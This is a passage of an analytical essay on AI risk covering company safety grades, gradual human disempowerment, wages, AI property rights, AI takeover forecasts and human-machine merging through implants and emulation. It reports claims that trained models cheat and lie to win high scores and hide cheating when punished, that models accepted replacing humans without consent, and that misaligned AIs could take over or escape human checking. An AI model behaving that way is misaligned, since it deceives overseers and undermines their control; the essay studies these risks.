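| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
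| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four received lower grades, three stayed level and only Meta improved. If the leaders were prompting the others to improve, the weaker companies' grades should have risen. Cumming (2025) had already reported in December, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that the top performers were widening their lead. He also reported some progress, as five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time.

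Seven reviewers working for an organization that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence gave these grades. Four companies didn't answer the latest survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The decline also covers only half a year. But it is consistent with what the companies themselves have written about their pledges, and those statements are stronger evidence than the grades.

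Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a milder account of the wider economy, where more organizations are adopting policies on responsible AI, though not fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI. Overall, the evidence suggests that competition spreads precautions that are visible and require little sacrifice, but weakens those that could make a company lose its lead. A company loses almost no customers by publishing a framework but could lose many by halting a training run, which is the same pressure found in models of racing teams. Amodei now seems to accept this, because he is asking for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development.

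### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if companies solve the safety problem and every AI does exactly what its owner asks. In their account, societies serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer the economy and the government by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But companies and governments have also stayed responsive because they need people to do the work, a need that has existed in every known society.

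In the economy, the process begins when one company replaces staff with AI that costs less and can work all night. Its competitors have to follow or lose business. Companies and students then stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which makes the machines more necessary. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. As labor's share falls, households have less to spend, and businesses focus more on other buyers. AI systems also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and checking each decision takes time that a competitor may not spend.

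Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, expects AI systems to increasingly deal with each other. "Human input is going to be rarer and rarer," she said in June 2026, according to Observer's *Anthropic Philosopher Amanda Askell Says Claude May Replace Her Job One Day* (2026).

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI can write, recommend and spread ideas without people, and can test thousands of versions to find the most gripping. It can also offer more patience and affection than most friends can. Kulveit and colleagues worry less about any one bad idea than about losing this limit on how much harm an idea can do.

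States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and often to let them vote. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either. If AI ran the police and the army, no soldier or police officer could refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and the government might stop a protest before it started. Elections could continue, but they would matter less if officials relied on AI to draft and explain the laws.

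Kulveit and colleagues support this with research on "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It found oil in 1969 and is still among the most democratic countries, but it was a stable democracy before the money arrived, and its citizens still work and pay high taxes. Norway's example is a good reason to settle who will share in AI profits, and who will control them, before the profits become large.

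Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these systems to correct each other would move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living as the state stopped depending on them. An unfriendly government would then have far more power over them than before. The companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

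Competition could shift authority from people to AI without any AI rebelling. A bank's AI makes profitable loans, a ministry's AI drafts efficient rules and a film studio's AI makes popular films, so inspectors who tested each one would find it doing its job. People might also choose to hand authority over to AI, but no such decision is needed, because anyone who accepts a disadvantage to keep people in charge loses ground to someone who doesn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the danger as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy would have to come after the AI was built, by managing its spread through society and ensuring that people's needs were met.

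### Poorer, or only less important?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land and energy. The two are easy to confuse. In a forum discussion of another paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one reader complained that "disempowerment" could describe a world in which people received less than 1% of all income and lived very well.

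The table shows how the two outcomes can come from the same trend. It sets today's economy at 100 and ignores changes in prices.

| Size of the economy | Share paid to workers | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 300 | 30% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

In the third row, workers earn more than they do today, although their share has shrunk to a sixth of what it was. In the fourth, they earn a third of what they do today, in an economy ten times as large. Nobody can yet predict which outcome is more likely, and if the third occurred, people might have little power to prevent the fourth from following.

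Estimates of how badly this could end are guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that people will gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. Very few people put the chance that high. Critch thinks this will most likely begin in the 2030s.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably criticizes gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their place. Millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some years, and they might well use them to stop the process. Gradual change leaves time for that, unlike a sudden takeover. But a country that restricted AI could fall behind those that didn't, and Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mainly as stopgaps. They suggest tracking how many important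 decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue to support human work and building AI delegates to represent people's interests, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

### When a machine works for two dollars an hour

The economic part of the argument is that a worker can't earn more than it costs to have an AI do the same work. Suppose an AI does a bookkeeper's work for $2 an hour, including chips and electricity. No employer then needs to pay a person more than $2 an hour for that work, or $4,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. A minimum wage doesn't help, because at the American federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, the employer uses the AI instead. Retraining helps only if the bookkeeper can learn work that AI doesn't also do for $2 an hour.

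Everyone in that position would have to live off their assets or money from the government, a charity or relatives. At a 5% annual return, an income of $40,000 a year requires $800,000 in savings.

Wages may rise before they fall. For example, a consultant who spends ten hours on a report and sells it for $400 earns $40 an hour. If AI takes over nine of those hours at $2 each, the consultant can finish a report every hour. Even if competition cuts the price to $100, that leaves $82 an hour, about double the old wage. But once AI can also do the last hour of work for $2, a whole report costs $20 to make and the consultant's hour is worth $2.

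Kulveit and colleagues include a graph with the same shape, based on a simple economic model, in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do everything. Wages can collapse this early because people who lose other work crowd into the jobs that remain. High wages are therefore a poor sign that workers are safe, and a government that waited for wages to fall could have very little time to act.

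Some work would survive because customers want a person to do it. Few people would watch a robot win a marathon, and many would prefer a human nurse. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, expects kindness and good communication to keep their value. But these customers also need an income, so this work can't support everyone if the rest of the economy pays people nothing.

### Would trade, property or law protect people?

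Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do comes from David Ricardo. In 1817 he showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to make. "Ricardo's Law" comes up in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026), during a debate over whether AI would have a reason to keep people around.

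Suppose an AI earns its owner $100 an hour by designing drugs and keeps books twice as fast as a person. An hour's worth of human bookkeeping takes the AI half an hour and costs the owner $50 in lost drug design. The owner gains by hiring a person for anything less than $50 an hour, even though the AI is better at both jobs. Now suppose chips become plentiful and the owner can run another copy for $4 an hour. That copy does two hours' worth of human bookkeeping for $4, so the most anyone will pay a person falls to $2 an hour.

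Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while AI capacity is scarce. It guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the pay will cover a person's food and rent. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the price of its feed. Stock (2026) argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that AI would keep people because they are so useful to it. This argument has the same weakness, because being useful is poor protection against a technology that is steadily taking over the work people do.

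People could live on income from what they own, since someone will own the machines. This works well for those who start with enough, but the poorer half of American households hold only about 1% of the country's company shares. Most people in poor countries own no part of any AI company, and their governments can't easily tax AI companies based abroad.

Ownership can also fail to preserve the influence of the rich. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year in an economy growing by 20%, after twenty years it has 2.7 times as much money but only 7% of its original share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most of them remained comfortable, so the example is much better evidence that owners could lose relative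 power than that they could become poor.

Both replies assume that property rights hold. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that they might if AI systems owned property themselves, because AIs would hesitate to rob people when any of them might be robbed next. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a related case for legal freedoms, which would let AI systems pursue their goals openly and give them less reason to deceive. Barnett forecasts in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments, so even AIs with goals of their own will have to work within society.

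Assadi and his host also discuss British settlers in Tasmania, a case that counts against his argument. In the early nineteenth century, the settlers took the island from its Aboriginal inhabitants, most of whom died. The settlers' titles to land stayed secure because everyone could tell who belonged to the protected group. AI systems could draw the same line between themselves and people. Assadi's argument is strongest when AIs are too varied to agree on such a line, and it fails if they can coordinate much better than people can.

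Even if everyone obeyed the law, AIs that owned property could outbid people for land and energy and pay for political campaigns. Anthony Aguirre argues in his paper *The Rights Monster* that legal personhood for AI could disempower humans, according to Bloggingheads.tv (2026). Kulveit and colleagues would consider limiting what AI may own, the opposite of Assadi's proposal. Starting with limits would be safer, since property rights are much easier to grant than to take back.

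### How would a larger population of AIs treat people?

If trade, ownership and law all failed, people would depend on the goodwill of AI systems that might outnumber them. Paul Christiano warns that there may soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. If there were 10 billion, each thinking ten times as fast as a person and never sleeping, people would do about 5% of the world's thinking.

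Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this on a podcast on November 27, 2026 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that society needs a serious plan and disagreed most clearly about timing. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks that unless the companies slow down substantially, misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years.

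They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people once AIs were far more numerous and intelligent than people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. They discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders, which matters a great deal because people are usually glad to be outnumbered by their grandchildren.

In *Beware Othering AIs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson favors seeing AIs as descendants. He argues that people pass their culture on to AIs as they do to children, and that AIs can learn to join civilization in the same way. He also warns that those treated as barbarians may start to behave like them. A reader objected that children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. The objection is strong because parents have years to discipline a child before the child could overpower them, and developers might have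 far less time.

There is already some evidence against relying on the good behavior of current models. Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers punish the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he expects the next kind of AI to be more ruthless than today's models. If he is right, we can infer little about future systems from how present ones behave.

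Even slight kindness from AI might be enough to keep people alive. According to *What are the best arguments for against AIs being slightly*, Christiano has argued that AI will plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. But people who keep pets also run factory farms, so the comparison is not very comforting. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate absolute disempowerment with cattle, which are fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

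A small experiment suggests that an AI model can seem nice without favoring human control. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked several leading models about the long-term future. Their answers generally favored a world with many powers over one ruled by a single AI, and they rejected deals with rogue AIs. But the models were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even without the humans' consent, and with people giving up decisions to AI if the welfare gains were large enough. The test took about two weeks to build and cost less than $20 to run, and answers to a questionnaire may not predict what a model would do. Still, companies and governments already ask these models for advice, and a model with such preferences could tilt many small decisions the same way.

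## Could people merge with machines and stay in charge?

People would depend less on AI treating them well if they were part of the most capable systems themselves. They could try to merge human and machine intelligence in three ways. The first is to work closely with AI that stays outside the body, as many people already do. The second is to connect a person to AI directly through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. This would be a step toward what de Garis's Cyborgs wanted. The third is whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a copy of a particular person's brain.

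### The case for merging

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. Otherwise, people might serve only as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

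Altman defined merging loosely enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. These examples are a problem for anyone who hopes that merging will keep people in charge. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his earlier post.

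Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more concerned with speed. He wants people to live in symbiosis with AI, but says "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow" (quoted in Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, 2024). He expects implants to move on from repairing injuries to "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026).

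The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees merging as an expansion of the brain. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots in the bloodstream, a technology that does not exist yet, will connect the cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that human intelligence will have grown about a millionfold by 2045.

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed speeding up defensive technology, argued in 2023 that people using tools with their hands could never match an AI that thought a thousand times as fast. FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin AI may surpass humans as the apex species* (2023) reports that he suggested brain-computer interfaces could cut a signal's round trip between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. He hoped people would then keep "meaningful agency" over the world.

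Altman's argument works only if nearly everyone merges. If some people merged and others refused, the conflict he wanted to avoid could break out between the two groups, much as de Garis predicted. All four writers also assume that the human part of a merged system would keep making important decisions.

### Do people and AI work better together?

Partnership with external AI is the only form of merging that most people can try today. A person describes a task, the AI does it, and the person checks the result or asks for changes. This needs no surgery, and the person can stop at any time. AI often makes people better at their work, but they can stay in charge only if a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Otherwise, a competitor can save money by leaving the person out.

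*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The results depended on whether the people or the AI were stronger at the task. When people sorted photographs of birds, they got 81% right, the AI got 73% and the two together got 90%. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI got 73% and the two together got 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

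Most of those experiments used AI that now looks primitive, but trials with chatbots have since found much the same problem, at least in medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American doctors to diagnose difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues (2025) got better results with a more carefully designed collaboration. Their AI gave its own opinion and then discussed where it and the doctor disagreed, which raised doctors' scores from 75% to between 82% and 85%. Neither version of the partnership did better than the AI alone.

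Members of the public gained even less. Bean and colleagues (2025) had about 1,300 people in Britain try to diagnose invented medical cases. The chatbots identified a relevant condition 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full case. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from several suggestions. A faster connection to the chatbot would not have helped them much, because they didn't know what to tell it.

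Chess shows how a partnership between people and machines can change as the machines improve. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs managed their machines better. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake.

The medical trials are already old by the standards of AI, and many jobs involve more than giving a correct answer. A doctor also knows the patient and takes responsibility for the decision. But people can't count on their skill to keep them in the partnership. If they stay, it will increasingly be because someone wants a person to decide, even if that has some disadvantages.

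### What brain implants can do now

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Ashlee Vance's Life magazine article *The Merge* describes the first operation, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of skull from Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes detect when nearby neurons fire, and software learns which patterns accompany which intended movements. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about it.

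Patterns of brain activity drift from day to day, so participants in Neuralink's trials used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software. Neuralink has since trained the software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, and CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that some participants now need only about ten minutes a week. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, software trained on one participant also worked for another after the company adjusted 1% of it.

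Few people have these implants. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by November. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026), American regulators have now let the company begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that can lead to an application to sell a device. Its implant remains experimental. The Texas company Paradromics (2026) completed its first long-term human implantation in June. In September it announced that the participant, a woman in Michigan, had used the device to talk with her grandchildren by phone in her own words.

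Implants that decode attempted speech are now the fastest way for a paralyzed person to produce text from brain signals. One Neuralink participant reached 75 words a minute within a week, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to the Russian report *«Телепатия»* (2026). The best record of everyday use comes from academic research. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis. He communicated more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. Another speech system averaged 78 words a minute. Typing with imagined finger movements is slower. One academic system produced 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed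 to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute.

The table converts these speeds into bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister assume five letters per word. They also assume only one bit per letter, because English is so predictable that each new letter adds little information.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
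|---|---|---|
| Academic implant, imagined typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's implant, attempted speech | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, attempted speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fastest academic average in the report on Harrell | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist using a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration in English | 160 | 13 |

Implants do better at moving a cursor. In October Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second, up from 10.39. The company puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10. Laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, as CHIP notes, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with one another or with those in the table. Even so, an implant now seems able to roughly match a hand on a mouse. That is a great help to people who can't move, but of little use to able-bodied people.

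Companies sometimes announce much higher figures. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second for its device, but that measures how much information the hardware can carry, not how fast anyone has communicated with it. The company published the figure before its first long-term human implant.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to reach far more of the brain without putting electrodes into it. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. The round valued the company at roughly $850 million, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. Merge Labs' researchers plan to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound, which can travel several centimeters into the brain, can detect their activity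 more easily. An early device might sit just outside the brain's protective membrane, and a later one might be worn on the head.

Merge Labs had no working device when it announced the plan. Getting the proteins into neurons would probably take gene therapy, and no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Another company, Aleph, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed ultrasound image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. But blood flow responds to neurons over seconds, so imaging it works better for finding where the brain is active than for following a thought as it forms.

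### Could a computer run a copy of a person?

Whole brain emulation would start with a scan detailed enough to show every connection between neurons. Researchers now make such scans by cutting preserved brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing them with electron microscopes and using software to trace each cell from slice to slice, which produces a wiring diagram. They would then write equations for how each neuron and connection behaves and run the whole system on a computer.

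Storing the result should be fairly easy. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of each would take at most about 50 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Making the scan is much harder. Researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimeter of human brain in 2024, and the images alone took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so its images would take up roughly 1.7 billion terabytes.

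Only brains much smaller than a human's have been mapped completely. In 2024 an international team published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A person has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many. In 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the animal's brain, and found 523 million connections.

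Researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but only by inventing most of the detail. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a model with 86 billion neurons. They used brain scans that show the broad paths between regions, and filled in the individual connections statistically. The model reproduced some large-scale patterns of brain activity, but it contained nobody's memories. A simulation of the fruit fly is much closer to an emulation, though of a far simpler animal. It used the real wiring diagram and correctly predicted which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed.

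Even a perfect wiring diagram doesn't directly show how strongly each connection acts, how chemicals change the brain's behavior, or how connections change with learning. In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of a tiny worm with only 302 neurons, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that reliably does everything the worm does. Better scanning will help with the fly and the mouse, but the worm's example suggests that simulating their brains will take more than scanning.

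### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that Musk has misjudged what slows people down. They collected measurements of how much information people take in or act on, and got about 10 bits a second across a wide range of activities. The measurements are based on how many different actions a person could have taken and how fast the person chose between them. A typist who writes 120 words a minute produces 10 letters a second, each worth about one bit. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

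Over an eight-hour working day, 10 bits a second comes to 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes of decisions, which is usually less than one phone photograph. Harrell's 1.9 million words, from nearly two years of conversation, amount to about 1.2 megabytes.

People take in information slowly even when they barely use their hands, so slow fingers can't explain the low rate. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A recent record holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Memory champions who study a shuffled pack of cards manage about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

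Their figure is a rough average. Their table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, and one study put speech at 39. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a far higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter here because directing an AI is a conscious task. Even at 50 bits a second, a day's decisions would fit into 180 kilobytes.

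Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves more room for improvement. All existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so nobody knows whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside the brain. Jiang thinks a vastly faster one is unlikely, partly because thinking evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. He expects implants with more electrodes to make fewer errors and save some effort, but he expects the gains to shrink as the speed at which a person forms the next intention becomes the limit.

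Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts the low rate for decisions but still wants faster implants. Angle runs Paradromics, so he has an interest in selling them. He points out that a device may have to record a lot of data to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short license plate. He also argues that people want to see, touch and move, and that giving a robot one-word commands is a poor substitute. His argument is a good reason to build better implants for disabled people, but it doesn't mean that implants will let anyone direct AI faster.

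A machine can produce decisions much faster than this. If a language model writes 75 words a second, then by the same rule it produces 375 bits a second, and a thousand copies produce 375,000. Someone supervising them all would contribute one bit for every 37,500 they produce.

### Can a slow person steer a fast machine?

People who favor merging can reply that a slow channel is enough if it carries goals. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address supplies only a few dozen bits, and the driver makes thousands of small decisions to get there. Jiang describes the body as already working this way: when someone turns the face of a Rubik's cube, they make one simple choice, and the spinal cord, the muscles and the feel of the cube guide the rest of the movement. Choosing one plan out of a million takes only twenty bits, or about two seconds at the human rate.

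This is a strong reply. The 10-bit limit doesn't by itself stop people from staying in charge, because presidents and company directors steer huge organizations with a few decisions a day. But they rely on subordinates who mostly understand what they want, share some of their values and can be fired. They also have to check whether things are going wrong, which takes far longer than making a decision.

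Suppose AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day on a manager's behalf, and the manager, who needs five minutes to check each one, can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If 1% of the decisions are bad, checking 96 at random has a 62% chance of finding at least one, so the manager would probably notice a widespread fault within a few days. If only one decision is bad, but disastrous, the chance of finding it in time is about 1%. Other AI systems could help by picking out suspicious cases, but then the manager has to trust those systems.

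Keeping a person in the loop at all is a competitive disadvantage. A project might once have needed ten hours of human work, including one hour spent on decisions that only a person now makes. If AI does the other nine hours' work 100 times as fast, that part takes 5.4 minutes and the whole project takes about 65. A rival that also lets AI make the decisions finishes in six minutes. A perfect implant might save the ten minutes the person spends typing and reading, but the project would still take 55 minutes, about nine times as long as the rival's. Buterin's interface would cut the delay in passing signals but not the time spent thinking.

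The gap is even wider in Kurzweil's forecast. If added computers increase human intelligence a millionfold, the biological brain will do about one-millionth of the thinking. It could still set the goals, but switching it off would save time and sacrifice almost no ability. The same incentive to remove humans drives the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and connecting people to machines does not reduce it.

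Emulation avoids this problem, because a copy of a brain could run as fast as the hardware allowed. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as a living person, it could do nearly three years of thinking in a day. But people who remained biological would be as slow compared with the copies as they now fear being compared with AI. Rivals might also remove parts of the emulated brain that weren't useful for work.

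A law could protect the role of the slower human part of a merged system by requiring a person to approve certain decisions. Trump and Xi have reportedly agreed to a similar requirement for major military decisions. Such a rule works only if rivals follow it too, and its benefit depends on people having the time and knowledge to refuse. It would work just as well if the person used a keyboard instead of an implant.

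### Whose intentions would the system carry out?

Brain signals are noisy, so software has to infer what the user wants. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". To do this well, the software combines the signal with a prior estimate of what the user wants. Suppose it has learned that a user wants option A nine times out of ten, and this time the signal is four times as likely if the user wants B. The odds are still nine to four in favor of A, so the software chooses A with 69% confidence, even though the brain signal pointed to B.

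This is statistically sensible, and most users would welcome it. But the weaker the signal, the more the result depends on the software's assumptions about what is likely, which come from the company that trained it. Predictive text on a phone has the same bias toward what people usually write, but the user can at least see the suggestion before sending it.

Jiang proposes that users confirm a decoded signal before it counts as their own communication. A person may prepare a word and decide not to say it, or feel an emotion without wanting to act on it, and an implant that reads more of the brain will pick up more of these thoughts and feelings. But confirming takes time and uses some of the few bits a second that the user can send. If users skip this step, the system gets faster because the AI is deciding what they meant.

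*Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, describes a hypothetical AI with enough access to brain data to state people's wishes better than they can. It would turn a half-formed idea into a finished essay in seconds. Such a tool might be useful, but a person who hadn't worked out the argument would find it hard to tell whether the result reflected their own thinking or the AI's.

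The companies that build interfaces also have close ties to the companies that build AI. Neuralink is testing a feature that lets a participant call up a Grok agent, Musk's own AI, by thinking "Hey Neuralink". This is very convenient for a paralyzed person, but it also means that a single owner could control both the device that reads the brain and the AI that acts on the reading. Devices that write signals to the brain would add another danger, since they could in principle change what the user wants. Ball favors stronger legal protection for data about a person's mind and asks how courts should treat requests for that data.

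Merging therefore does not solve the problem of aligning AI. If the machine part has its own aims and does most of the thinking, connecting it directly to a human brain increases its influence over the person as well as the person's influence over it. An emulation has the great advantage of starting with the original person's values. But whoever ran the computer could copy, edit or switch off the emulation, and a million copies of one ambitious person would be a new kind of threat to everyone else.

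### Who would be able to merge?

Even if merging kept people in charge, at first it would do so for only some of them. Core Memory estimates that the gene therapy needed for Merge Labs' approach would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more per adult. Musk has announced "high volume" production of Neuralink's implants, but The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push* quotes the head of a rival company who took that to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising toward the low thousands. Even at 100,000 people a year, implants would take about 820 years to reach 1% of the world's population.

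Production could grow much faster with a mass market, and some surgery is already done on a mass scale: surgeons perform more than 20 million cataract operations a year. But healthy people have little reason to accept brain surgery for a device that is no better than a computer mouse, and regulators would want strong evidence that it was worth the risk. Merge Labs therefore has good reason to hope to avoid deep surgery, even if its particular method fails.

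Ball thinks brain augmentation is probably the only way people will keep up with AI, and that each person should decide whether to do it. He worries most that opting out may be impossible. If merged workers earned ten times as much as others, employers would have little use for anyone else, so few people could afford to use their right to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) objects that advocates describe merging as inevitable and universal, when it could remain limited to a small, privileged group with far more power over everyone else than today's rich have.

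Partnership with external AI is much easier to share than brain implants, because a company can serve one more customer at very little cost. A free chatbot reaches people who will never have an implant. Companies decide how good the free version is, but a government that wanted its citizens to keep up could pay for better access far sooner than it could pay for implant surgery.

### Would any of this arrive before superintelligence?

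People already work in partnership with AI, so partnership is the first form of merging. It will also be the first to lose its value, because people contribute less as AI gets better at the things they know.

Musk promised in October 2026 that Neuralink's output would far exceed the fastest speech or typing "in a few years", according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). Implants might well overtake speech in accuracy or convenience for some tasks by then. But they could far exceed its speed only if Zheng and Meister were wrong about the limits of thought, and nothing Neuralink has published so far shows that they were. Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, expects its work to take many years, while AI's time horizons are doubling every few months.

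Human emulation looks further away still. Scientists haven't mapped a whole mouse brain, and a person's is about a thousand times as large. AI could speed up the work enormously, but AI that could solve the remaining problems of neuroscience would probably be close to superintelligence. Research toward emulation could also hasten AI, because engineers who understood how the brain learns could build those principles into machines long before anyone could copy a whole person.

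People could merge with machines before AI overtakes them if governments halted or slowed AI for long enough. A halt as long as the one Scher and colleagues have in mind would give brain science time to advance, although more slowly than with powerful AI to help. Anyone who hopes to merge first therefore has a strong reason to support a delay. Under open competition, advanced AI will almost certainly arrive while the best implants still help a few hundred or a few thousand patients speak and move a cursor.

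## Why are there more than three options?

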